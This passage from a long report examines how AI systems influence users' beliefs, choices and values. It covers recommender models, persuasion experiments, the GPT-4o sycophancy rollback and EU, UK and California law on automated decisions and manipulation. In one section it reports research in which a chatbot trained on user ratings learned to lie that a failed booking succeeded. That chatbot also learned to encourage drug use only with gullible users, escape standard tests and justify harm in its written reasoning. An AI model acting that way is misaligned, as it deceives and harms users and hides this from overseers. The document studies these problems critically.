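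Giving every possible self a veto seems too generous, because a self who would exist only if the system had manipulated the person could block something the actual person wants. Designers could exclude selves who result from manipulation, but they would first need to know which changes count as manipulation, a judgement this objective was supposed to let them avoid. Carroll and colleagues accept that such judgements are hard to avoid. They add that if a system can do nothing that is clearly good for its users, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

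### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that designers know every reward function a person could have and how each action would change it. Carroll and colleagues think this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing an objective remains difficult even with perfect knowledge. They are right about the choice of objective, but this doesn't show that a real recommender, which has to learn by trial and error, would discover the policy that converts Bob.

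It is also unclear what doing nothing means for a feed, which has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit this is somewhat arbitrary. A different default would change what counts as influence, and therefore what the cautious objectives allow.

A cognitive state can include moods and biases as well as values. Someone who turns down breakfast because he has just eaten has not changed his values, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a change of reward function. But developers often can't distinguish such cases from changes in values with the techniques they use to learn what people want.

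The model's most important omission for autonomy is that people can't directly score a change in themselves. Bob can rate the videos, but the model doesn't separately represent what he thinks of becoming someone who likes them, which is the attitude Christman's test depends on. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score the change from one reward function to another, which would bring the model closer to the philosophical accounts.

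### Training a chatbot on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether real training produces such policies. The researchers further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated ones, then repeated the process.

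They used four kinds of conversation:

- Users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well for encouraging them. It learned to do so.
- Users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which they couldn't see. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.
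- Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The original model had shown almost none of it, except in some conversations about risky choices. The smoking conversations come closest to Bob's case, because the chatbot influenced people's actions in order to get better ratings later. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic because it assumes the harmful choice turns out pleasantly.

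Not everyone would probably reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also tried having only some users reward this. They gave these users traits suggesting gullibility or too much dependence on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harm only with them. A company that read 50 random conversations would, on average, find one with such a user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

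Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training made little difference to the chatbot therapist, even when it supplied up to three quarters of the data, but it did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking conversations, where the chatbot couldn't get the ticket, this stopped it from lying about the ticket, but it then learned to get good ratings by persuading users not to want one. This resembles the fox's solution, except that the chatbot, not the user, causes the change.

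When asked to write out its reasoning before answering, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But it suggests that reading a model's stated reasons would not reliably reveal the problem.

The users were simulated, and the researchers instructed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what training does if some users give such ratings, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues argue that a very small minority would be enough to produce the behaviour. They found similar behaviour in larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters, though these are still small by current standards. They also rewarded the models over only one or two turns of conversation, because training over more turns was unstable.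 This meant they couldn't test whether a system would accept low ratings for a long time in order to change someone.

### Whether people reward agreement

If people generally prefer answers that agree with them, ordinary training would encourage sycophancy even without gullible users. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. They separated deserved agreement, such as agreeing that Paris is in France, from *inappropriate agreement*, which means endorsing something that the answer should correct, qualify or resist.

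In three collections of human ratings, people preferred the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, though the two answers were most often equally agreeable. People's preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, which is reasonable. But the collections differed on moral and interpersonal claims that were wrong. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, people favoured the more agreeable answer to these claims by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which gathers ratings from five countries to study differences in values, they favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

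This weakens the simple explanation that chatbots flatter people because people prefer flattery. Much seems to depend on whom a company asks and what it asks them to judge. Still, even a weak preference could have a larger effect after training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which the effect depends on whether sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would agree with a false claim in 30 of 100 attempts, but that 6 of the 10 best-scoring attempts agree. Training it towards high scores will make it agree more often, even if raters see little difference between most of the answers. The paper reports that measuring this overrepresentation across several models and datasets predicted the direction in which the models' behaviour changed.

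Companies also use AI models as judges during training, and these can introduce the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, including empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They trained a small model with instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points relative to suppressing them. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. Because the researchers chose the 20 values for their likely effect, the result shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how common it is.

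The largest effect came from personal information supplied after training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. The profiles and questions were synthetic, but real assistants increasingly store this kind of information. The effect is also relevant to reward lock-in. If an assistant agrees more readily that a woman should open a café because it knows she has always dreamed of it, it strengthens that wish and makes her less likely to reconsider it.

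A chatbot's agreement can also change what people believe. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, describes reports of delusional spirals in which people told a chatbot they were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them. The chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting an ordinary explanation. Relatives who read the conversations said the chatbot's supportive phrases had become part of the users' evidence for the delusion. These are individual reports, and some of the people may have become deluded anyway, but the reports show how agreement could strengthen a belief that a person at first doubted.

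### The GPT-4o update

Training on users' approval seems to have gone wrong in ChatGPT in 2025, when it had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

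The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said ChatGPT's memory of users made the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that it did so generally. The company called this an early assessment. Because it made several changes at once, its account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed.

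The tests before release failed to catch the problem, as one would expect from Williams and colleagues' results. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it. User approval is a poor way to detect sycophancy, because the fault is that the model pleases users too much.

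OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem affected the whole industry and had no easy fix. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users soon tire of, just as a longer horizon helps with clickbait. But it would not help someone in Bob's position, because his ratings would keep improving for as long as the company measured them.

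## What studies show about AI influence on beliefs and choices

Bob exists only in a mathematical model, and language models simulated the users who rewarded a chatbot for encouraging drug use. Research on real people has to distinguish between three things an AI system might change: opinions, choices and values. A chatbot could change the opinion of the woman who wants to leave her job and open a café, so that she now thinks cafés in her town make money. It could change her choice, so that she resigns. Or it could change her values, so that she cares more about independence and less about security. Any of these can change without the others. For example, she might resign because a chatbot persuaded her to act on opinions and values she has held for years.

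Most experiments with chatbots have measured opinions. Fewer have measured choices, and very few have measured values.

### A week of conversations with Claude

The largest study of ordinary use comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for their potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or press her into putting economic needs ahead of the forest, against her own values. It could also draft a public comment that doesn't express her position, which she submits because she is short of time.

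These categories cover both threats to autonomy, machine decision-making and preference manipulation. Distorted actions come from decisions that people delegate, such as what to tell a partner. Delegation can also distort value judgements, as when someone asks the assistant who is in the right and eventually adopts its values in place of her own. False beliefs can change what a person wants even if her values stay the same. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a piece of land is just scrubland is unlikely to campaign to save it.

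Sharma and colleagues distinguish potential from actual distortion. A conversation has potential for distortion if it gives the assistant an opening to cause it, even if no harm results. Signs of actual distortion include a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that the assistant wrote.

| Category | What counts as severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
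|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

Severe cases are rare, but milder ones are fairly common when people discuss their private lives. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The figure was roughly 5% for health and wellness and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Severe cases can still be numerous. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, a number Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

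The assistant agreed with what users already believed, including that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. It did this far more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. When users asked whether they were in the wrong, it called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". It also wrote complete romantic messages and told users how many hours to wait before sending each one. Some users who delegated these decisions regretted the messages as soon as they sent them, because the words did not feel like their own.

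In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average in all three categories. Conversations with signs of actually distorted actions or value judgements (this sample did contain some of the latter) scored well below average, probably because those signs include expressions of regret. But conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still scored above average, since someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to complain. A company that trained its model on such ratings would reward it for distorting users' beliefs, which is the distortion they are least able to notice.

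Anthropic's own training signal seems better than raw ratings, but not by enough to solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues used a standard preference model, which scores answers by how well people are likely to receive them, to choose among Claude's answers to 360 invented prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not change the rate of disempowering answers much.

### How far to trust the rates

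Each rating covers a single transcript, so the study can't follow anyone over time. Someone who acts on bad advice and never mentions it again is not counted in the figures for actual distortion. This matters most for value judgements, where the study found no cases of actual distortion. To be counted, a user would have had to recognise the distortion and say so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had shifted over a year would probably not recognise it, so the zero is very weak evidence that such changes don't happen.

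Sharma and colleagues conclude that their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, but errors by the rater, another version of Claude, could also make them too high. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is a loose standard for counting rare events. Wrongly flagging one ordinary conversation in about 5,500 would produce a rate of 0.018% even if nobody had acted against their values.

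Anthropic was also studying its own product, so it has an interest in the result, and outsiders can't read the conversations. The researchers have published their rating instructions so that others can apply them to other assistants, where they expect different rates. In the sample of rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or only the kind of user who leaves a rating had changed.

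"Potential" includes a lot of harmless use. A woman who can't find the words to end a relationship may ask Claude to write the message, recognise it as exactly what she means, and send it. The study might count this as potential for distorted action, but Prunkl would see it as voluntary delegation that went well.

### Conversations designed to persuade

Researchers also can't tell from a record of conversations whether an assistant caused a person's belief, since someone who already believes her neighbours are spying on her may seek out an assistant that agrees. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to conversations at random.

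The largest set of studies on AI influence is about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Nineteen language models tried to persuade people on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. People who talked to the most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, ended up 11.8 points closer to its side than people who had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with an earlier version of GPT-4o moved people 41% further than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of such conversations remained.

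Whether this threatens anyone's autonomy depends on how the models persuaded people. The most effective instruction was to give people facts and evidence, which sounds like the rational persuasion that Susser and colleagues consider respectful. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, and a false claim deceives the listener even when a machine presents it politely. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, expect a system instructed to change people's opinions to mix rational and manipulative methods. Manipulation therefore accounts for only some unknown part of the 11.8-point shift.

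Personal information made surprisingly little difference. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases also details such as age and party. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than one, which counts against the fear that hypernudging will exploit each person's hidden weakness, at least in a single political conversation. Personalization may work better in other settings. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Matz and colleagues in which messages that ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than generic ones, including on how much people were willing to pay. An assistant that has talked to someone every day for a year also has far more information about them than a questionnaire provides.

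Moving a slider to report a changed opinion takes little effort, so a later pair of experiments tested whether AI could persuade people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 adults in the UK. Some talked to a model that urged them to sign a real petition, for example on nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while a control group talked to a model about a neutral topic. After about seven minutes of conversation, the first group was 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the other. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. The group urged to sign also gave a little more money to the organisation behind the petition.

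The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few versions to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. But who was affected also suggests that the two effects are separate, since the models changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition and produced signatures mainly among people who already had.

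The models often changed a choice without changing the opinion behind it, like the chatbot that finally gets the woman to resign. This could be good for autonomy when, for example, a supporter of disarmament who had never got round to signing anything acts on her own values. But one of the eight strategies had the model play on people's emotions, and another had it make them anticipate regret. A person can sign something she agrees with because she felt pressured. Raz's condition of independence would distinguish these two kinds of signature, but the total number of signatures doesn't show how many there were of each.

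### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Writing assistants that suggest the next few words are a less obvious influence than a chatbot that argues with the user. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one side, and both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side.

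*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two further experiments, with 2,582 people, in which biased suggestions again moved people's views closer to the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this influence "the subtlest of manipulations". Warning people that the assistant was biased did not prevent the shift.

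People may not simply accept whatever an AI assistant suggests. The writers studied in *Reactive Writers* (2026) accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant offered. A writer who half believes both sides of a question will find plenty to agree with on whichever side he sees, and he may never get to the thoughts he would have had alone. He endorses each sentence he accepts but doesn't choose which ideas he is shown, which is the complaint Prunkl makes about filtered feeds.

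These experiments measured attitudes right after the writing, when people may simply have wanted to be consistent with what they had just written. The researchers also deliberately biased the assistants, so the results don't show how strongly assistants on the market lean, or on which topics.

### Persuasion in everyday use

In nearly all of this research, participants were paid to discuss a chosen topic. People who use a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may never give it a chance to persuade them. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters use it. After four weeks for people to get used to it, the researchers randomly divided them into two groups. For the next eight weeks, the first group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic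 income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it could bring up the subject without arousing suspicion. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some people in the second group had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the covert campaign by about one.

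This is largely because the subject hardly came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered it, although the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to steer people towards economics. Politics in general is a small part of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis from late September 2026, weeks before the American midterm elections, in which about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

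The argument's rarity only partly explains the small covert effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive it was still only 0.068. A passing remark in a conversation about household budgets is probably less persuasive than a sustained argument. Timing also exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's effects did in the 2025 trials, about 0.14 would be left after a month. That would still be four times the covert effect, down from ten.

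The covert campaign was also partly detectable. People who used the persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company would have trouble influencing its users both strongly and secretly. This is reassuring for elections, though the evidence comes from one experiment on one issue.

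The evidence is less reassuring for subjects that people bring up themselves. In a smaller test on the same platform, the researchers paid everyone to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to be positive about social media for some people and balanced for others. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. People choose the subject when they ask an agent to shop for them or consult an assistant about their marriage. If covert influence works mainly where the user has chosen the subject, personal and commercial decisions are more exposed to it than votes.

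### Earlier research on recommender systems

Claims about recommender systems also became more modest, as striking early findings gave way to small measured effects. In 2003, Dan Cosley and colleagues had users of a film website rate films again while the site displayed a predicted rating, which the researchers had sometimes raised or lowered by a star. The new ratings moved towards the displayed number, an effect called *anchoring*, but on average by only part of a star. Like the changed ratings that Adomavicius and colleagues found, this shift does not necessarily mean that users' tastes changed.

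The Facebook experiment by Kramer and colleagues caused an outcry in 2014, partly because the company had not told its users about it. Its effect on their posts was real but tiny. Among 689,003 users over one week, those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own. The sample was large enough to make even this difference statistically significant, but such a small change in wording is a poor guide to how people felt.

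The most serious charge against YouTube was that its recommendations radicalised people by leading them from ordinary videos to extremist ones. Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked what 1,181 Americans watched in 2020. They found that few people watched extremist channels, that those who did mostly already held strong racial or gender resentments, and that YouTube rarely recommended the channels to anyone else. In 2025, Naijia Liu and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 9,000 people used a copy of YouTube with politically slanted recommendations. The slant had only limited effects on their opinions.

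These audits don't fully rule out harm from the older system, because YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to show fewer borderline videos. They also measured political views, mostly over short periods. None of them would have detected the change in the man who lost interest in cooking, because his politics stayed the same, he never watched anything extreme, and the change took a year.

### Following a machine's advice

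Many people who ask a chatbot about their health or their marriage follow its advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received occasional suggestions. Among those who discussed a problem, giving the model personal details about the user raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%.

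Someone who asks for advice, considers it and acts on it is using her own judgement, so taking advice is not in itself a loss of autonomy. The participants in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues had also chosen which kind of problem to discuss. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people followed high-stakes advice about as readily as trivial advice, more than 60% of the time. But very little of the advice was bad, and a filter removed the harmful replies before anyone saw them, so people may have followed serious advice because it was sensible. The trial also relied on participants' reports of what they had done, and it had no comparison group that discussed the same problems with a friend.

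People who got advice on a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than people who chatted about hobbies, and by the follow-up there was no difference between the groups. This is a fairly demanding test, since one conversation seldom solves a career problem. Still, the finding weakens a common defence of delegation, that people give up some control in return for better results. The Oxford Internet Institute similarly reports that people who used language models to decide what to do about medical symptoms did no better than people who used traditional methods.

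Flattering advice from chatbots can change how people treat each other. Powers Health's *Want a bootlicking yes man* (2026) describes a study in which people discussed conflicts with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot became more certain they were right and less likely to apologise or make amends. They did not see its advice as flattery, and rated sycophantic and ordinary chatbots as equally objective. A man who asks such a chatbot whether he owes his sister an apology still decides whether to call her, but he does so after a source that seems neutral has told him he is right.

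### Changed wants and changed values

Advice from a machine may also change whom people want to ask next time. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for their next conversation of this kind. The researchers asked about this choice right after the conversation, so the experiments can't show how long the preference lasted.

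Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model every day for five days. Participants felt closer to the model each day, at about the same rate whether or not it had information about them. By the end, people in two of the three groups had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The third group, whose model used a questionnaire they had filled in, did not, perhaps because that model seemed more like a machine. However, the study had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so the change might have come from spending five days thinking about difficult relationships rather than from the chatbots.

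A preference for one adviser over another is different from a value. *Constructive Alignment* describes a series of layers, with immediate wants at one end and abstract values, such as security and achievement, at the other. Values change much more slowly. So when a study finds that people's opinions or habits have changed, it doesn't follow that their underlying values have changed too.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values directly. They asked 200 Americans to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. After each dilemma, participants filled in a standard questionnaire about which values mattered most to them. Some participants discussed only the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The control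 group read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had written.

People who had talked to a model shifted towards personal concerns, especially ambition and success, and away from concern for others and for tradition. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations relative to the control group and was similar for all three models. It had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone handled alone.

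Although nobody's values changed for long, a brief change can still matter because people make some permanent decisions quickly. Rahman and colleagues point out that the values active at the moment of choosing best predict the choice. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether to take a better-paid job in another city, away from her partner. If she accepts within the hour, while ambition matters more to her than usual, she will have taken the job even if her values return to normal that evening.

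Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found a more durable effect in a much smaller sample. Fifty-three people recruited at the University of Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though only 26 people contributed to that figure. Ratings of acts that people had not discussed in moral terms stayed the same.

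These numbers may overstate the chatbot's influence, because it always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time. The average for the other acts could hide this drift if it combined high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but a larger experiment that randomly chose which way the chatbot pushed would be a better test.

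Despite the paper's title, the studies measured judgements about particular acts rather than moral values. Someone can decide that promoting a relative is less serious than she thought and still value fairness as much as before. People also did not consistently change how severely they wanted to punish the wrongdoers, which would be odd if their moral values had shifted.

Lasting changes in reported values do seem possible when somebody sets out to cause them. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise without AI that still had a detectable effect on people's value priorities four weeks later. To test whether ordinary use of feeds or assistants does the same, researchers would need to measure people's values before they start using them and again over months or years, and compare them with similar people who don't. Even then, a questionnaire could show that a value had changed, but not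 whether the new one would pass Christman's test.

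## Laws on automated decisions and manipulation

The law on automated decisions is older and more settled than the law on manipulation. France restricted some automated decisions in 1978, and the European Union (EU) followed in 1995. The law on manipulation may lag partly because manipulation is much harder to prove. A bank sends a letter when it refuses a loan, but researchers can't yet tell whether a year of using an AI assistant changes someone's values, and a court would have no better way to find out.

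### Article 22 and credit scores

The EU's main rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of credit or a job application would normally qualify. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision.

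In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's decisions to dismiss certain drivers were "solely" automated because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. If symbolic involvement were enough, a company could avoid the law by paying a clerk to approve whatever the software produced. By the court's standard, the manager who turned down Mikhail Arroyo because of an unexplained criminal-record report would struggle to show that a person had made the decision.

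The EU's Court of Justice dealt with another loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender would not have known how the score was calculated. The Court also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not the person invokes it.

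It is still unclear how strongly a lender must draw on a score for this ruling to apply. A teacher dismissed because of a secret score, as in Houston, would have a good case under it. Loomis would not, because criminal courts come under a separate EU directive. That directive has a similar rule, but the judge also relied on other evidence.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer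 may see.

This ruling protects much of what Rubel and colleagues call practical agency. If an applicant learns that she would have passed with a different postcode, she knows what to contest. She still can't make the lender reverse its decision, because Article 22 gives her a hearing but no right to a loan. Regulators have begun to punish companies that withhold explanations. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain properly why its software had rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit.

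### The digital omnibus

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025 in a package called the digital omnibus. Its draft specified that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the draft moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Nearly any lender could employ people to read applications. If that possibility no longer counted against automation being "necessary", the contract exception could cover most automated lending.

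National governments, which meet in the Council of the EU, seem to have been unwilling to go this far. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a draft compromise in the Council appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The proposal was still before the Council and the European Parliament in July, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), so the original wording remained law.

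The omnibus's amendments to the EU's AI Act moved faster and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The AI Act classes most software for credit scoring and hiring as high-risk, and its rules for such software include human oversight and a right to an explanation of some decisions. EDRi complains that the amendments weakened the Act before key safeguards fully applied.

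### Britain and California

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, which took effect in February 2026, reverse the default, so companies may now automate most significant decisions as long as they provide safeguards afterwards. The old restrictions now apply mainly to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

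California's privacy regulator adopted rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" in 2025, and businesses that already use it must comply by January 2027. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the software's output, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is more specific than the text of Article 22, and the manager in Arroyo's case would fail it.

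| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Ban with three exceptions | Permission with safeguards, except for most uses of sensitive data | Permission after notice, usually with a right to opt out |
| Which decisions count as automated | Those without real human involvement, including scores on which another company draws strongly | Those without meaningful human involvement | Those in which software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement |
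| What the person can do | Ask for a human, contest the decision and get an explanation | Ask for a human, contest the decision and get information about it | Opt out beforehand, or appeal to a human if the business offers that instead, and ask how the software was used |

California's opt-out has one advantage for autonomy, which is that an applicant who reads the notice and lets the software judge her comes closer to delegating the decision than one who can only contest it after someone has imposed it. But the notice helps only people who read it, and employers can refuse the opt-out for some hiring tools.

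These laws would offer little protection against a legislature. California's rules bind businesses, not the state. Article 22 lets governments authorise automated decisions by law, if the law includes suitable safeguards. Louisiana's parole law gave Calvin Alexander no chance to contest his score before the board, so a similar European law could be challenged for lacking those safeguards.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

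Article 5 of the AI Act bans a short list of uses of AI, two of which concern influence. The bans have applied since February 2025, and breaking them can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(a) bans a system only if it meets all of these conditions:

- **Technique.** The system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
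- **Distortion.** The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- **Harm.** The decision causes someone significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission's first draft, in 2021, covered only subliminal techniques. The final text is much broader. It covers a technique's aim or its effect, so a regulator doesn't always have to prove what a company intended. Under the Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, a system can count as manipulative even if it learned its techniques in training without anyone intending it to. That describes the chatbot that learned to encourage drug use by training with simulated users. The guidelines exclude lawful persuasion, which they describe as open and respectful of people's autonomy. The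 guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice could read Article 5 differently.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. The teenager who sees an advert for skin cream when she feels worthless is vulnerable because of her age. One advert probably wouldn't harm her enough, but a year of them might if they contributed to an eating disorder. The Act's preamble says that harm can build up over time, and the guidelines count psychological and financial harm as well as physical injury.

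Unlike most philosophical accounts of manipulation, the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires harm. According to Susser and colleagues, the man whose friends secretly talked him out of an evening of martinis was manipulated, even though he was better off for it. Article 5 would not protect him from an AI system that did the same. The limit can reasonably be defended, since a company should not risk 7% of its turnover over trivial influence. But it means that the Act protects people's autonomy only from manipulation that also harms them.

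### Deceptive interfaces and personalised feeds

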